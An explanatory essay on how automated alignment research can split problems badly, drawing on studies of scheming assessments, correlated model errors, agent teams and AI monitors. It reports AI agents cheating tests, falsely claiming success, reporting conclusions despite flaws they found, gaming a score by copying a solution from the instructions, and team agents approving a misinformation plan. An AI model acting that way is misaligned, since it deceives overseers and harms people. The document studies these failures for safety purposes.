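Bowkis and colleagues picture AI development as a series of agents, each more capable than the last. Copies of Agent N work with human researchers to align Agent N+1. They then produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming (strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate is high enough, the developers deploy Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. So the assessment must also cover whether people will be able to judge Agent N+1's own research.

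At first, people choose the research directions and assemble the assessment. Later, agents propose the directions, invent the metrics and write more of the assessment, while people act like a funding body that reviews the results of its grants.

The argument assumes that the first agent is not scheming, and sets aside deliberate sabotage. It has five steps.

1. Nobody can safely put a powerful AI where it could do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. Researchers have to study proxies, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much the results reveal about the real system.
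2. Such judgements are "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". They have no clear criteria for success, and people judge the answers in systematically flawed ways. By contrast, recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy but easy to supervise.
3. Agents that learn from flawed human judgement will make mistakes that human reviewers tend to miss.
4. Some mistakes will be in individual pieces of research. Others will arise when somebody combines pieces that are each correct.
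5. Later research may not correct these mistakes in time, because an overly optimistic assessment can lead developers to deploy a misaligned agent first.

Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' mistakes to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. Agents also make mistakes that a person would not think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which can reveal to a model that it is being tested. Reviewers will also have far more research to check, and some of it may rest on arguments that no human can follow.

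The argument depends heavily on its fifth step, which applies fully only to an agent whose first serious failure would be irreversible. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and they gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. They could be wrong for decades without disastrous consequences. Developers of today's AI models can also recover from some mistakes, since they regularly find bad behaviour after release and correct it in the next version.

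### Which parts concern the split?

Much of the argument is about execution errors, such as convincing but false proofs. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time. These figures are a reason to doubt that agents will report an impossible subtask, but they aren't evidence about subtasks that an agent can complete and nobody should have assigned.

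The argument covers several kinds of decomposition error. A proxy test for honesty can mislead even if every agent runs it correctly. If agents also invent the metrics, a flaw in one metric affects all the research that optimises it. Somebody also has to judge whether the research as a whole covers enough ground, and any gap is a missing subtask. Bowkis and colleagues raise this last problem only in a footnote, although it is the closest of these to a bad top-level split. They say much more about combining the results.

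### Ten papers that share an assumption

In one example, ten papers each give evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. All ten rely on the persona selection model, which is roughly the idea that a language model learns many characters from its training text and that later training selects one of them. Anyone who treats the papers as independent will conclude that the risk is low, but if the persona selection model is wrong, the evidence in all ten may fail.

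Bowkis and colleagues give no numbers, but invented ones show how large the effect can be. Suppose the initial chance that the agent is scheming is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and each paper's results are three times as likely if the agent is not scheming. Ten independent papers then divide the odds by 3¹⁰ = 59,049, which leaves odds of 1 to 236,196, or a chance of about 0.0004%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case the papers would look equally reassuring whether or not the agent was scheming. The ten results could then come from a scheming agent either because all ten happened to mislead or because the assumption was false. Compared with an agent that is not scheming, the probability of getting these results from a scheming one is

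0.9 × (1/59,049) + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.1.

The ten papers together therefore divide the odds of scheming by only 10, which leaves them at 1 to 40. The chance of scheming is then about 2.4%, nearly 6,000 times the first estimate.

| Evidence and how the planner combines it | Chance of scheming |
| --- | --- |
| No papers | 20% |
| Ten papers, treated as independent | 0.0004% |
| Ten papers, each allowing for its own assumption, treated as independent | 0.003% |
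| Ten papers, allowing once for the shared assumption | 2.4% |
| A thousand papers, allowing once for the shared assumption | 2.4% |
| Ten papers, after a test cuts the chance of a false assumption to 1% | 0.25% |

The third row shows why more careful solvers would not fix this. A team that allows for the 10% chance that its assumption is false will report that its paper favours "not scheming" by 2.5 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. That figure is correct for one paper, but a planner who multiplies ten such figures still gets a risk estimate more than 900 times too low.

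More papers of the same kind would also barely reduce the risk, whereas one team that tested the assumption could reduce it by a factor of about ten. Nobody was assigned to test it. The split therefore omits a subtask and uses a wrong rule to recombine the results.

In this case, the teams could find the problem by comparing their papers, because every paper would mention the persona selection model. Other connections are harder to spot. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of results can depend on one another even when no two of them do. For example, suppose three tests each miss 50 out of 100 scheming agents, and for any two tests, there are 25 agents that both miss. Each pair looks independent, because two independent tests that each miss half the agents would be expected to both miss a quarter of them. A reviewer who had checked every pair would expect 12 or 13 agents to get past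 all three tests. But if the third test misses exactly those agents that the other two both miss or both catch, 25 get past all three.

The connections can also change. Many papers may assume that an agent cannot manipulate its own training. If Agent N+1 learns to do this, they all fail at once, even though the papers haven't changed.

One reader of the paper compared this to finance before 2008. Analysts had estimated how likely loans were to default together using data from years when house prices only rose. Each model fitted the data, but the combined position still failed when prices fell. Evidently, professionals can make this kind of mistake even with a great deal of money at stake.

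Another reader objected that people who know some AI-generated research is bad will give all of it less weight, so the main result would be wasted work rather than false confidence. That is a reasonable prediction about cautious readers, but the right discount is hard to guess. To reach the correct answer in the example, a reader would have to treat each paper as favouring "not scheming" by only 1.26 to 1, or by 1.02 to 1 if there were a hundred papers. The right discount depends on how much the papers share, which the reader does not know.

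### Why existing oversight methods may not combine the results correctly

Bowkis and colleagues argue that debate, iterated amplification and similar methods cannot yet handle an overall safety assessment.

In the original form of debate, a claim rests on a deductive argument, so it is true if every subclaim is true, and combining the answers takes no further judgement. In a safety assessment, each subtask instead returns a probability, such as the chance that Agent N+1 answers a certain type of question honestly, given the results of one paper. Separate probabilities do not determine a joint one, as in the example of the two safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. A judge could therefore correctly approve all ten figures of 2.5 to 1 and still accept the wrong combined figure.

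An obvious fix is to add a subtask to estimate how likely the results are to be wrong together. Prover-estimator debate already requires such estimates each time a claim is divided. But ten results that can each be right or wrong have 1,024 possible combinations, and somebody has to judge whether the estimate is any good. Nobody has shown a protocol doing this reliably for a body of alignment research, though nobody has proved that it can't be done.

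Some of the subtasks would also remain fuzzy. For example, experts might disagree about how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned small model is to Agent N+1. Bowkis and colleagues think dividing the assessment still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but they regard it as an open question how often this is true in alignment research.

### Carlsmith and Leike on what people can check

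In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) is more hopeful because he thinks people can check much of the research by experiment or formal proof. He compares most empirical alignment research to ordinary science, where people have a good record of telling strong work from weak. He worries about conceptual research, such as identifying new threats or planning an overall strategy, because people can only think and argue about it and have a poor record of judging it.

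Carlsmith proposes automating the empirical research first. Agents could then run huge numbers of experiments on supervising AI, reading its internal workings and detecting scheming. The results would make it easier to trust AI systems with the conceptual research.

This is a good answer to the worry about execution errors. The worry about a bad split is harder to answer. Carlsmith concedes that even a safety case for a human-level automated researcher is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into one accurate estimate of risk. He is cautiously optimistic that this will not require major new ideas or much help from AI. His disagreement with Bowkis and colleagues is therefore largely about the amount of conceptual work, which nobody has measured. The amount matters because a few people can read a dozen papers and list what they assume, but they would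 have to delegate that task if there were 10,000.

Carlsmith also doubts that a giant team of average online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, however many small tasks someone divided it into. Yet he suggests that agents with limited, short-term tasks may be less likely to scheme, since they do not need long-term goals. Such narrow tasks would also make them less able to notice a bad split, so a developer may have to accept more of one risk to reduce the other.

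In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argues that alignment increasingly looks solvable, based partly on automated audits like those Petri runs. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) was better aligned than Sonnet 4.5 (September), which was much better than the models from May. Simple additions to the training data had reduced one type of misbehaviour to nearly zero.

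Leike expects that people will only need to build an automated researcher, rather than align a superintelligence directly. It must be as good at alignment research as they are, and they must trust it more than themselves. Because alignment research is their own field, they should be able to understand its work. He adds that researchers can already score progress in many areas. The success of Anthropic's agents against ten alignment failures later in 2026 supports this claim.

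He also admits that automated alignment research is a hard fuzzy task, and that his team made little progress on such tasks in 2025. To compensate, he suggests letting models try many ideas, filtering the findings and replicating the most interesting ones many times. He notes that decisions based on research taste take up only a small fraction of researchers' time.

These remedies would catch careless experiments but do little about a bad split. Replications that share the original paper's assumption are like the thousand papers in the table, which leave the risk at 2.4%. A team may spend only an afternoon choosing which ten questions to study, but every later result depends on that choice.

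Leike's point about readable work is stronger. A tree has only one top-level split, however many agents do the research, and people can examine that split if they understand the plan. They may still need time to find the fault. Alignment researchers took years to question the split between outer and inner alignment, even though they could see all of it.

### Do AI researchers make the same mistakes?

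Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the paper on automated alignment, commented on Leike's essay. Pfau was also optimistic that AI would soon speed up alignment research, but thought the essay had overlooked a risk. Human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. If one model or a few closely related ones do all the research, they may all miss the same thing.

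Pfau added that nobody can isolate the fuzzy judgements and check only those. An agent that writes a program for an experiment also decides what to plot and which patterns to mention, so the whole project is full of small judgements.

Leike agreed that correlated mistakes were a concern, but he expected people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, which would let them notice a repeated mistake and change the agents' instructions. He also thought most of the small judgements did not matter much. Pfau then raised a different problem, which was that an agent that has read and written many papers may develop a sense of which directions are promising without being able to explain it. People would have to either follow its choices without understanding them or give up much of its speed. A top-level split chosen this way would give a reviewer very little to examine.

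There is good evidence that models make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean they rose and fell exactly together. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

The gap makes a large difference to the value of a second opinion. If n forecasters have equally variable errors with correlation r, averaging their forecasts multiplies the variance of the error by

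(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

Averaging three forecasters with a correlation of 0.2 reduces the variance by 53%. At a correlation of 0.77, averaging three reduces it by only 15%, and no number of forecasters could reduce it by more than 23%.

Better models may make this worse. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that as models become more capable, their errors become more similar. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors also overlap more between models from the same developer or with the same basic architecture. Accurate models agree more often simply because they are right, and both studies adjust for this.

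Looking inside the models does not automatically provide an independent check. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compares the written judgements of 15 models with downloadable weights to judgements that probes try to read from the models' internal activity. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as errors in the written judgements, and harder to detect.

It is plausible that models would also choose the same bad split of a research problem, but this is an inference, because all four studies use questions with definite answers. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's work on ten alignment failures, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Of the agents' methods against sycophancy, 98% used the same basic approach, which was also the dominant one in earlier research. On some other failures,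 the agents changed their approach when another scored better, but an agent choosing how to divide alignment research has no such score to guide it.

### What agents do when they can see more

Agents who see the whole project could question the plan, which is probably the best reason to expect that someone would notice a flawed split. But recent experiments suggest that access to the whole project is not enough on its own.

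Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, had agents write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which is fatal in the task if missed. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 patients in the test group had sepsis, and treating 27 of them at $4,000 each while discharging everyone else at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide which goal mattered more.

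A single agent did the whole job in some runs. In others, a manager agent divided it into eight modules and gave each to a different agent, all running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. Two less capable models had gaps of about 1 and 5 points. On a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models tested, so more capable models were not consistently better or worse in teams.

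The team members shared a folder and could have run the complete program. But teams did so less often than single agents, noticed harmful results less often, and were less likely to try to fix the ones they noticed. In a statistical analysis, these differences accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but less of the gap on the news task. In effect, the manager's split left out the subtask of making sure the whole program was safe. The agents could have discovered this, but they mostly kept to their own modules.

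An agent that does a whole project alone may not fix a bad plan either. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI systems on 100 research tasks, most taken from recently published papers. Each agent received a summary of what scientists knew and what remained unexplained, then planned the research, carried it out and wrote a final report. In 82.5% of the 800 runs, the agent found a critical flaw when reviewing its own work but still reported the same conclusion. In 52.5%, one of its experiments did not test the hypothesis it was meant to test.

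An AI judge produced these figures. It agreed fairly well with human experts on a sample of 50 runs, but Fei and colleagues are less confident in its labels for failures of self-review, including those behind the 82.5%. The systems were also several months behind the best ones of December 2026.

One run shows that an agent can recognize a bad allocation of effort and still continue with it. The task had six sub-problems, and the score was the average of the six results. One sub-problem scored −12.1, and the agent correctly noted that it was dragging down the average. After a failed attempt to fix it, the agent spent its remaining effort on a sub-problem it was already doing well on, improving that score from 0.38 to 0.79. This raised the average by 0.07, whereas halving the loss on the worst sub-problem would have raised it by about 1.

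These results offer the optimists some encouragement. When an agent writes down a fatal flaw, a person who reads the self-review can act on it, and only someone who reads just the conclusion would miss it. However, Fei and colleagues point out that nothing in a run can reveal a hypothesis the agent never considered. Similarly, a missing subtask leaves no written record of the flaw for a reader to find.

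An agent's check on its own work can also repeat its mistake. In one case from *Into the Unknown* (2026), which tested agents on open scientific problems, an agent wrote a program to confirm that it had run every required experiment. The program checked the list of experiments the agent had launched instead of the original plan, so it missed the required experiments that were not on that list. The agent kept relying on the program in later reviews.

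### Scores, and tests of the whole

A fixed score makes research easier to check but can also hide flaws in the question. In one of Fei's tasks, an agent had to learn to solve equations from example data. It found the exact solution to one of them in the instructions, submitted that and never opened the data. It got a nearly perfect score without doing the research. A person could see this immediately from the agent's program, but not from the score alone.

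Chen and colleagues chose failures with established benchmarks partly so that fixes could be judged by test results rather than a person's impression. They accept that their findings may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise. A score protects well against execution errors on the question it measures, but not against overlooking other questions.

Whether a flawed split stays hidden depends most on whether anybody tests the combined result before relying on it. If the French railways had run one new train through an old station before ordering 341, they would have found the problem even though no single specification was wrong. They would not have needed engineers who questioned the plan or a second company with different habits. A realistic test of the combined result can expose a bad split even when every solver has a narrow view and they all miss the same things.

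Only partial versions of such tests exist for alignment. Developers can try a training method on a larger model, as Anthropic did with its weak-to-strong method, or put all their fixes into one model and repeat every test. These tests would catch many bad splits, but they would not settle whether an agent is scheming, because a scheming agent may behave well until it has a real opportunity to do harm. This argument is reasonable, but it concerns future systems, and nobody has demonstrated it with one.

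Nobody has given a group of AI researchers a deliberately flawed split of an alignment problem and counted how often they, or the people supervising them, noticed the flaw, so the claim that it would stay hidden is an inference from experiments on smaller tasks. The claim is fairly convincing for a project in which related models work on narrow questions, people look mainly at the scores, and the first full test is deployment. It is much weaker for today's projects, where people can still read the plan and a mistaken plan usually wastes months of work.

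## What can catch a bad split before its results are used?

A bad split does the least harm if somebody finds it before the solvers start. At that point there are no results to test, so the planner has to explain why the split is sound.

### Justify the split itself

Software engineers do this formally when a program is too large to check in one piece. They check each part under assumptions about the rest of the system, then check that the rest of the system meets those assumptions. *Learning Probabilistic Systems from Tree Samples* (2012) describes this technique, which is known as assume-guarantee reasoning. The notation ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ means that part M ensures property P whenever its surroundings satisfy assumption A. The simplest rule for two parts is:

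if ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩ holds and M₂ always satisfies A, then M₁ and M₂ together ensure P.

Suppose one team at a company builds a monitor for an AI agent's commands. The monitor can check 100 commands a minute and lets any others run unchecked. The company wants no command to run unchecked (P), and the monitor ensures this if at most 100 commands arrive per minute (A). Another team limits each of the agent's three subagents to 50 commands a minute, as the planner asked. Both teams did their jobs correctly, but 150 commands can arrive in a minute, and 50 of them will then run unchecked. To use the rule, somebody has to show that the subagents together satisfy A, and will notice that their combined limit is 150 commands a minute.

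*Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves a version of this rule by contradiction. In the example, if the rule's conditions held and a command still ran unchecked, whatever the subagents did to cause this would be something A allows. The monitor would then have failed while A held, which contradicts what its team had shown. The paper also proves that whenever the combined system ensures P, some suitable A exists. A complete description of the other part would work, but then dividing the work saves no effort, so the difficulty is to find a short assumption.

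That is also the main drawback. According to the review *Handling state space explosion in verification of component-based systems* (2017), people traditionally wrote the assumptions by hand, which severely limited the method's practical use. For a part with finitely many states, an algorithm can find the weakest assumption that works, as *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) explains. In the example, this is "at most 100 commands a minute". A limit of 40 would also protect the monitor, but it would rule out some harmless subagents.

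The simple rule does not allow circular arguments. For example, a company could not argue both that its agent is safe because the monitor catches its mistakes and that the monitor is good enough because the agent makes few mistakes. *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (2025) proves a rule that permits some circular arguments, and extends the simple rule to more than two parts.

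Assume-guarantee reasoning is good at exposing overlooked dependencies, but it cannot show whether P is the right property to prove. If checking every command doesn't prevent the harm the company is worried about, that harm can still happen even though the proof is correct. The method also requires a precise description of every part, which nobody has for most questions in alignment research.

Safety engineers use a looser version that works in ordinary language. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, discuss a claim that a company tested some software properly. The claim rests on three subclaims: the method for judging test results is sound, the test procedure is sound, and the software tested is the software in use. These subclaims imply the conclusion only if they cover everything that could make the testing unsound. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore add a "side claim" that nothing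 else could make it unsound, and this side claim needs its own evidence. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) likewise bases confidence in a conclusion on both the premises and the justification for inferring the conclusion from them.

A side claim would have helped the French railways. A planner who had to write "the current specification describes every platform on the trains' routes" would have needed evidence for it, and measuring a few old stations would have shown it was false.

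Early in a project, nobody may know whether a list of subtasks is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a side claim labelled "something missing here", with no evidence for it. In a rough calculation, the planner might assign 95% confidence to each well-supported claim and 1% to this placeholder. Three well-supported claims then give 0.95³, or about 86%, but including the placeholder reduces the result to 0.9%. The number is deliberately exaggerated so that nobody forgets the gap. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply confidences only if the claims are independent.

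They also ask whether the evidence for a claim could equally well appear if the claim were false, which helps to identify a test that measures a stand-in. For evidence e and claim c, one measure of its weight is

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c)).

Suppose a model that isn't scheming passes an honesty test 95% of the time. If a scheming model would pass 20% of the time, a pass has a weight of 0.65. If the scheming model would also pass 95% of the time, the weight is zero, however carefully the solvers ran the test. Bloomfield and Rushby think rough judgements such as "high" and "low" are usually enough.

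A separate team can also argue for the opposite conclusion. This "countercase" succeeds if it shows just one serious flaw in the original argument. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that a team working completely independently may raise objections unrelated to that argument.

They report some success in teaching these ideas to engineers and managers, but no experiment measuring how many mistakes side claims catch. Ought's experiment is a reason for caution, because judges who checked this kind of inference missed the gap in the argument about the film banned in China. Writing down a side claim gives someone something specific to doubt, but that person may share the planner's blind spot.

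### Make several splits and compare them

Several planners could divide the same root question without seeing one another's work. If each of five planners has a 20% chance of omitting a necessary subtask, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five omit it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. Most of the evidence on whether such mistakes are independent comes from programming.

In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program from one specification. A computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether the versions fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random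 tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million more.

The programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 gave the right output in more than 99.9% of the tests. If version i fails on a fraction pᵢ of tests, and failures are independent, the probability that at least two versions fail on the same test is

1 − P₀ − P₁, where P₀ = Π(1 − pᵢ) and P₁ = P₀ × Σ pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ).

The chance that at least two versions fail on the same test is 1 − P₀ − P₁, where P₀ is the chance that no version fails and P₁ is the chance that exactly one does. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) uses the measured failure rates to calculate that, if versions failed independently, there would be about 127 shared failures in a million tests. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, including two tests on which eight of the 27 programs failed together.

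One of the shared mistakes resembles a missing subtask. The program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, and it could do this by checking the angle they form at one of the points. The points are in line if this angle is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student remembered only one of these cases. Students at different universities still made some of the same mistakes. The program by the student with the most experience of this kind of software also shared several faults with others.

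Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They cautioned that their result came from one small program and did not make the method useless. After the method's supporters criticised their work, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* stressed that the experiment had examined only whether failures were independent.

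Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They used 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the entry test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected. Many programs made the same mistake when deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They calculated the circle through all three points, but if the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle also contains them. This mistake appeared in programs from different companies' agents and in all three languages.

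Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of that reduction probably came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, since the other 47 failed 173 times on average.

Voting among copies of one model is less effective than voting among different models. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and voting among five achieved 44%. When all the programs came from the same model, these figures fell to 27% and 24%. Changing the prompt, even to request an unconventional solution, made little difference. The models were well behind the best ones of late 2026, but a planner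 who wants a second opinion should probably try a different model before a different prompt.

None of these experiments compared ways of splitting a research problem. A planner comparing several splits can collect every subtask that appears in any of them and require a reason for leaving one out. A majority vote, by contrast, would drop the subtask covering the old platforms if only one of five splits included it.

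This works unless all the planners forget the same thing. Suppose that in seven projects out of eight, the subtask is easy to think of and each planner misses it 10% of the time. In the remaining project, it is obscure and each planner misses it 90% of the time. A single planner still misses it 20% of the time overall, but the chance that all five miss it is now

7/8 × 0.1⁵ + 1/8 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 7.4%.

Five splits are still much better than one, but the risk is more than 200 times the estimate that assumed independence. The planner also can't expect to measure the risk accurately. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at the reliability needed when lives are at stake.

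Drawing up five plans takes much less work than carrying out one. Carrying out two plans takes about twice as much work, but it lets the planner compare their final answers too. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their outputs differed. A planner could similarly stop the project whenever two plans give different answers, without first deciding which is right. Even if the answers agree, both plans may share a false premise.

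### Show solvers the root question and let them object

Solvers who can see the whole project may still ignore it, as the agents writing the sepsis program did. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore tried several changes to the team.

They gave the agents a group chat. They had separate reviewers, the other programmers or the manager review each module, sometimes with instructions to consider the safety of the whole program. In other versions, they told all eight programmers that they were personally responsible for safety, or told them to report any concern to the manager. None of these changes reliably brought the team up to the level of a single agent. Two others worked better:

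- The manager named one of the eight programmers as safety lead. The lead was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could change any file, including other agents' work.
- Before dividing the task, the manager wrote a document that set out what safety required of the whole program, and shared it with everyone.

The next table shows the average gain over the original team across the five models, in percentage points of sepsis cases caught. The last column shows how much of the gain was statistically associated with agents testing the whole program, noticing harm and trying to fix it.

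| Arrangement | Gain in cases caught | Share of gain linked to testing, noticing and fixing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 62% |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 84% |

The lead seems to have helped mostly by doing the job that the manager's split had left out. The document hardly changed how often agents tested the program, so Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made them more cautious within their own modules. The combination was also the most reliable for the news recommender, where it brought every model but one to within a few points of a single agent's score.

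Making one agent responsible worked better than making all of them responsible. However, the researchers already knew that safety was being neglected and told the lead to look after it, so the result does not show whether a lead would notice a subtask that nobody had thought of. They also tested only Anthropic's models and used another Claude model to judge from the records what the agents had done.

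Objections can also fail to reach anyone who will act on them. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams with single agents on earlier versions of the two programming tasks and on ten consulting jobs. They based the jobs on cases in which US regulators had accused companies of breaking the law. One job was to work out how a regional bank could increase its profits, which a real lender had allegedly done by discriminating against borrowers.

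With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. To find out why, Shen and colleagues read the teams' records. Agents with a broad role raised ethical concerns, whereas those that only made financial projections or searched the web did not. Other agents ignored the objectors' emails and then stopped writing to them. In one run on the news task, an agent proposed recommending as much misinformation as possible. Another agent, which had written a more balanced program itself, was asked to approve the proposal and did so without mentioning the conflict.

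Single agents sometimes refused a consulting job, which earned a perfect ethics score, but these refusals explained only about 22% of the difference between single agents' and teams' scores. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing who had written them also judged the teams' proposals less ethical, giving them an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for single agents' proposals.

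The explanation is less certain than the difference itself, because Shen and colleagues did not vary how narrow each role was while keeping everything else the same. The difference also depended heavily on the model. With Opus 4.5, it nearly disappeared on the consulting jobs and the sepsis task but remained on the news task. OpenAI's models showed no consistent difference. In the later study by Srinivasan and colleagues, gaps of about 35 points reappeared on the sepsis task with two newer models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

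Solvers therefore need both a copy of the full plan and someone who can change it and must answer their objections. An agent whose colleagues can stop emailing it has no such person. Giving solvers both the plan and such a person adds reading time, produces false alarms and weakens Christiano's protection against attacks. It can expose missing subtasks and conflicts between subtasks, but rarely a false premise that all the solvers share.

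### Test the whole

A trial of the combined result can expose any kind of decomposition error, including ones nobody has thought of, but it has to resemble real use closely enough. The new French trains that were too wide for some older stations would have passed a trial that used only new stations.

Testing also has to be long enough. A program that fails once in 1,000 uses has an 82% chance of passing 200 random tests, which is how faulty programs got into Knight and Leveson's experiment. To be 95% sure that the failure rate is below 1 in n, testers need about 3n trials without a failure, or about three million trials for a rate below one in a million. They also have to report every trial because, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out, almost any system will eventually pass a given number of tests if testers ignore the earlier failures.

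A check that takes less work is to have one solver attempt the undivided problem and compare the results. Both studies of agent teams found that the teams were less safe by comparing them with a single agent. The comparison can be useful even if nobody knows the right answer. On the news task, 30 of the 50 single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as filtering out articles with sensational headlines. Of the 50 teams, 37 relied on a language model alone, mostly without any such safeguards. Somebody comparing the two designs would at least have asked why one had no filter.

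The single solver only has to do something different enough from the team to raise a question about the split, even if its result is no better. This doesn't help if the solver makes the same mistake as the planner, or if the problem is too large for one solver to attempt seriously. For a large project, one agent might instead work through a small version or write a two-page plan for the whole.

The full trial may be impossible for alignment, because developers cannot safely give a powerful AI system a real opportunity to do serious harm, and a scheming system may behave well without one. Bowkis and colleagues think developers can test their methods reliably only on models weaker than people. Such models often state bad intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive, so methods that work on them may not work on stronger models. Anthropic's *Automated researchers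 mitigate alignment failures* acknowledges a similar limit. Its audits are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour, and the researchers did not test whether the improvements last after extensive further training on other tasks.

Developers can still test the planner. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using finished research projects that are too recent for a model to have learned about. The planner could divide the original question, other agents could do the subtasks, and the researchers could compare the result with the known answer. If the planner's splits lead to wrong answers on 15 of 50 finished projects even with excellent solvers, nobody should trust its split of an unfinished project without further checks. Good results would be weaker evidence, because the test includes only projects that people managed to finish.

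They also suggest having one team hide errors in a collection of research papers while a second team, with help from AI agents, tries to find them. The same exercise could measure how well any check in this section works, if the first team hid flaws in the plan as well as in the papers.

### Condense the research into something people can read

People may be unable to check thousands of papers, even if each one is good. Bowkis and colleagues propose compactification as an alternative to having an agent choose the most important papers, which would make the review depend on that agent's choice. From time to time, an agent would produce a few new research outputs that capture what the whole collection has taught. A second agent would read only these and try to predict the original papers' conclusions. More accurate predictions would give a higher score, which developers could train agents to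 raise.

People would then have a few outputs to examine instead of thousands, which could help them notice a shared assumption. A reader may never question the persona selection model if a thousand papers each mention it in passing, but it is harder to overlook in a ten-page account where every conclusion depends on it. Fewer pieces of evidence can also be connected in fewer ways.

However, the proposed score rewards a summary for accurately predicting the papers' conclusions, even if those conclusions are wrong. If all the papers rest on a false premise, a summary that repeats the premise can get a perfect score. The score also can't reveal a missing subtask, because there are no papers on it to predict. Rare exceptions barely affect the score either. Suppose 998 papers find no sign of scheming and two find signs of it in very long conversations. The summary "no sign of scheming" predicts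 99.8% of the conclusions correctly but omits the two that matter most. Developers could give surprising results more weight, but somebody would have to decide which ones are important.

Bowkis and colleagues list the idea as a direction for future research and report no test of it.

### Which check for which error?

Nobody has measured how often each check catches each kind of error, so the entries below are judgements based on the evidence above.

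| Check | Missing subtask | Wrong rule for recombination | Overlooked dependency | Shared false premise | Stand-in measure | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written justification of the split | Fair | Good | Good | Fair | Fair | Low to moderate |
| Several splits by different planners | Good | Fair | Fair | Poor | Fair | Low |
| Informed solvers and a lead who can change the plan | Fair | Fair | Good | Poor | Fair | Moderate |
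| One attempt at the undivided problem | Good | Fair | Fair | Poor | Fair | Low to moderate |
| Realistic trial of the whole | Good | Good | Good | Good | Good | High, sometimes impossible |
| Condensed research | Poor | Fair | Fair | Fair | Poor | Moderate, untested |

In an invented example, a company wants to let an AI agent do research for a month without supervision. It expects the agent to take 100,000 actions and will accept at most one harmful action that its monitor misses. One team finds that the agent attempts something harmful about once in 10,000 actions. Another finds that the monitor misses 5% of the harmful actions that testers planted. The planner multiplies the figures and expects ten harmful attempts, of which the monitor will miss 0.5.

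To justify this calculation, the planner has to write down the assumption that the monitor misses the agent's own harmful actions no more often than planted ones. A researcher checks this on 40 recorded attempts by the agent. The monitor misses 12 of them, or 30%, which raises the estimate from 0.5 to 3. The company then improves the monitor until it misses only 8% of such attempts, which lowers the estimate to 0.8.

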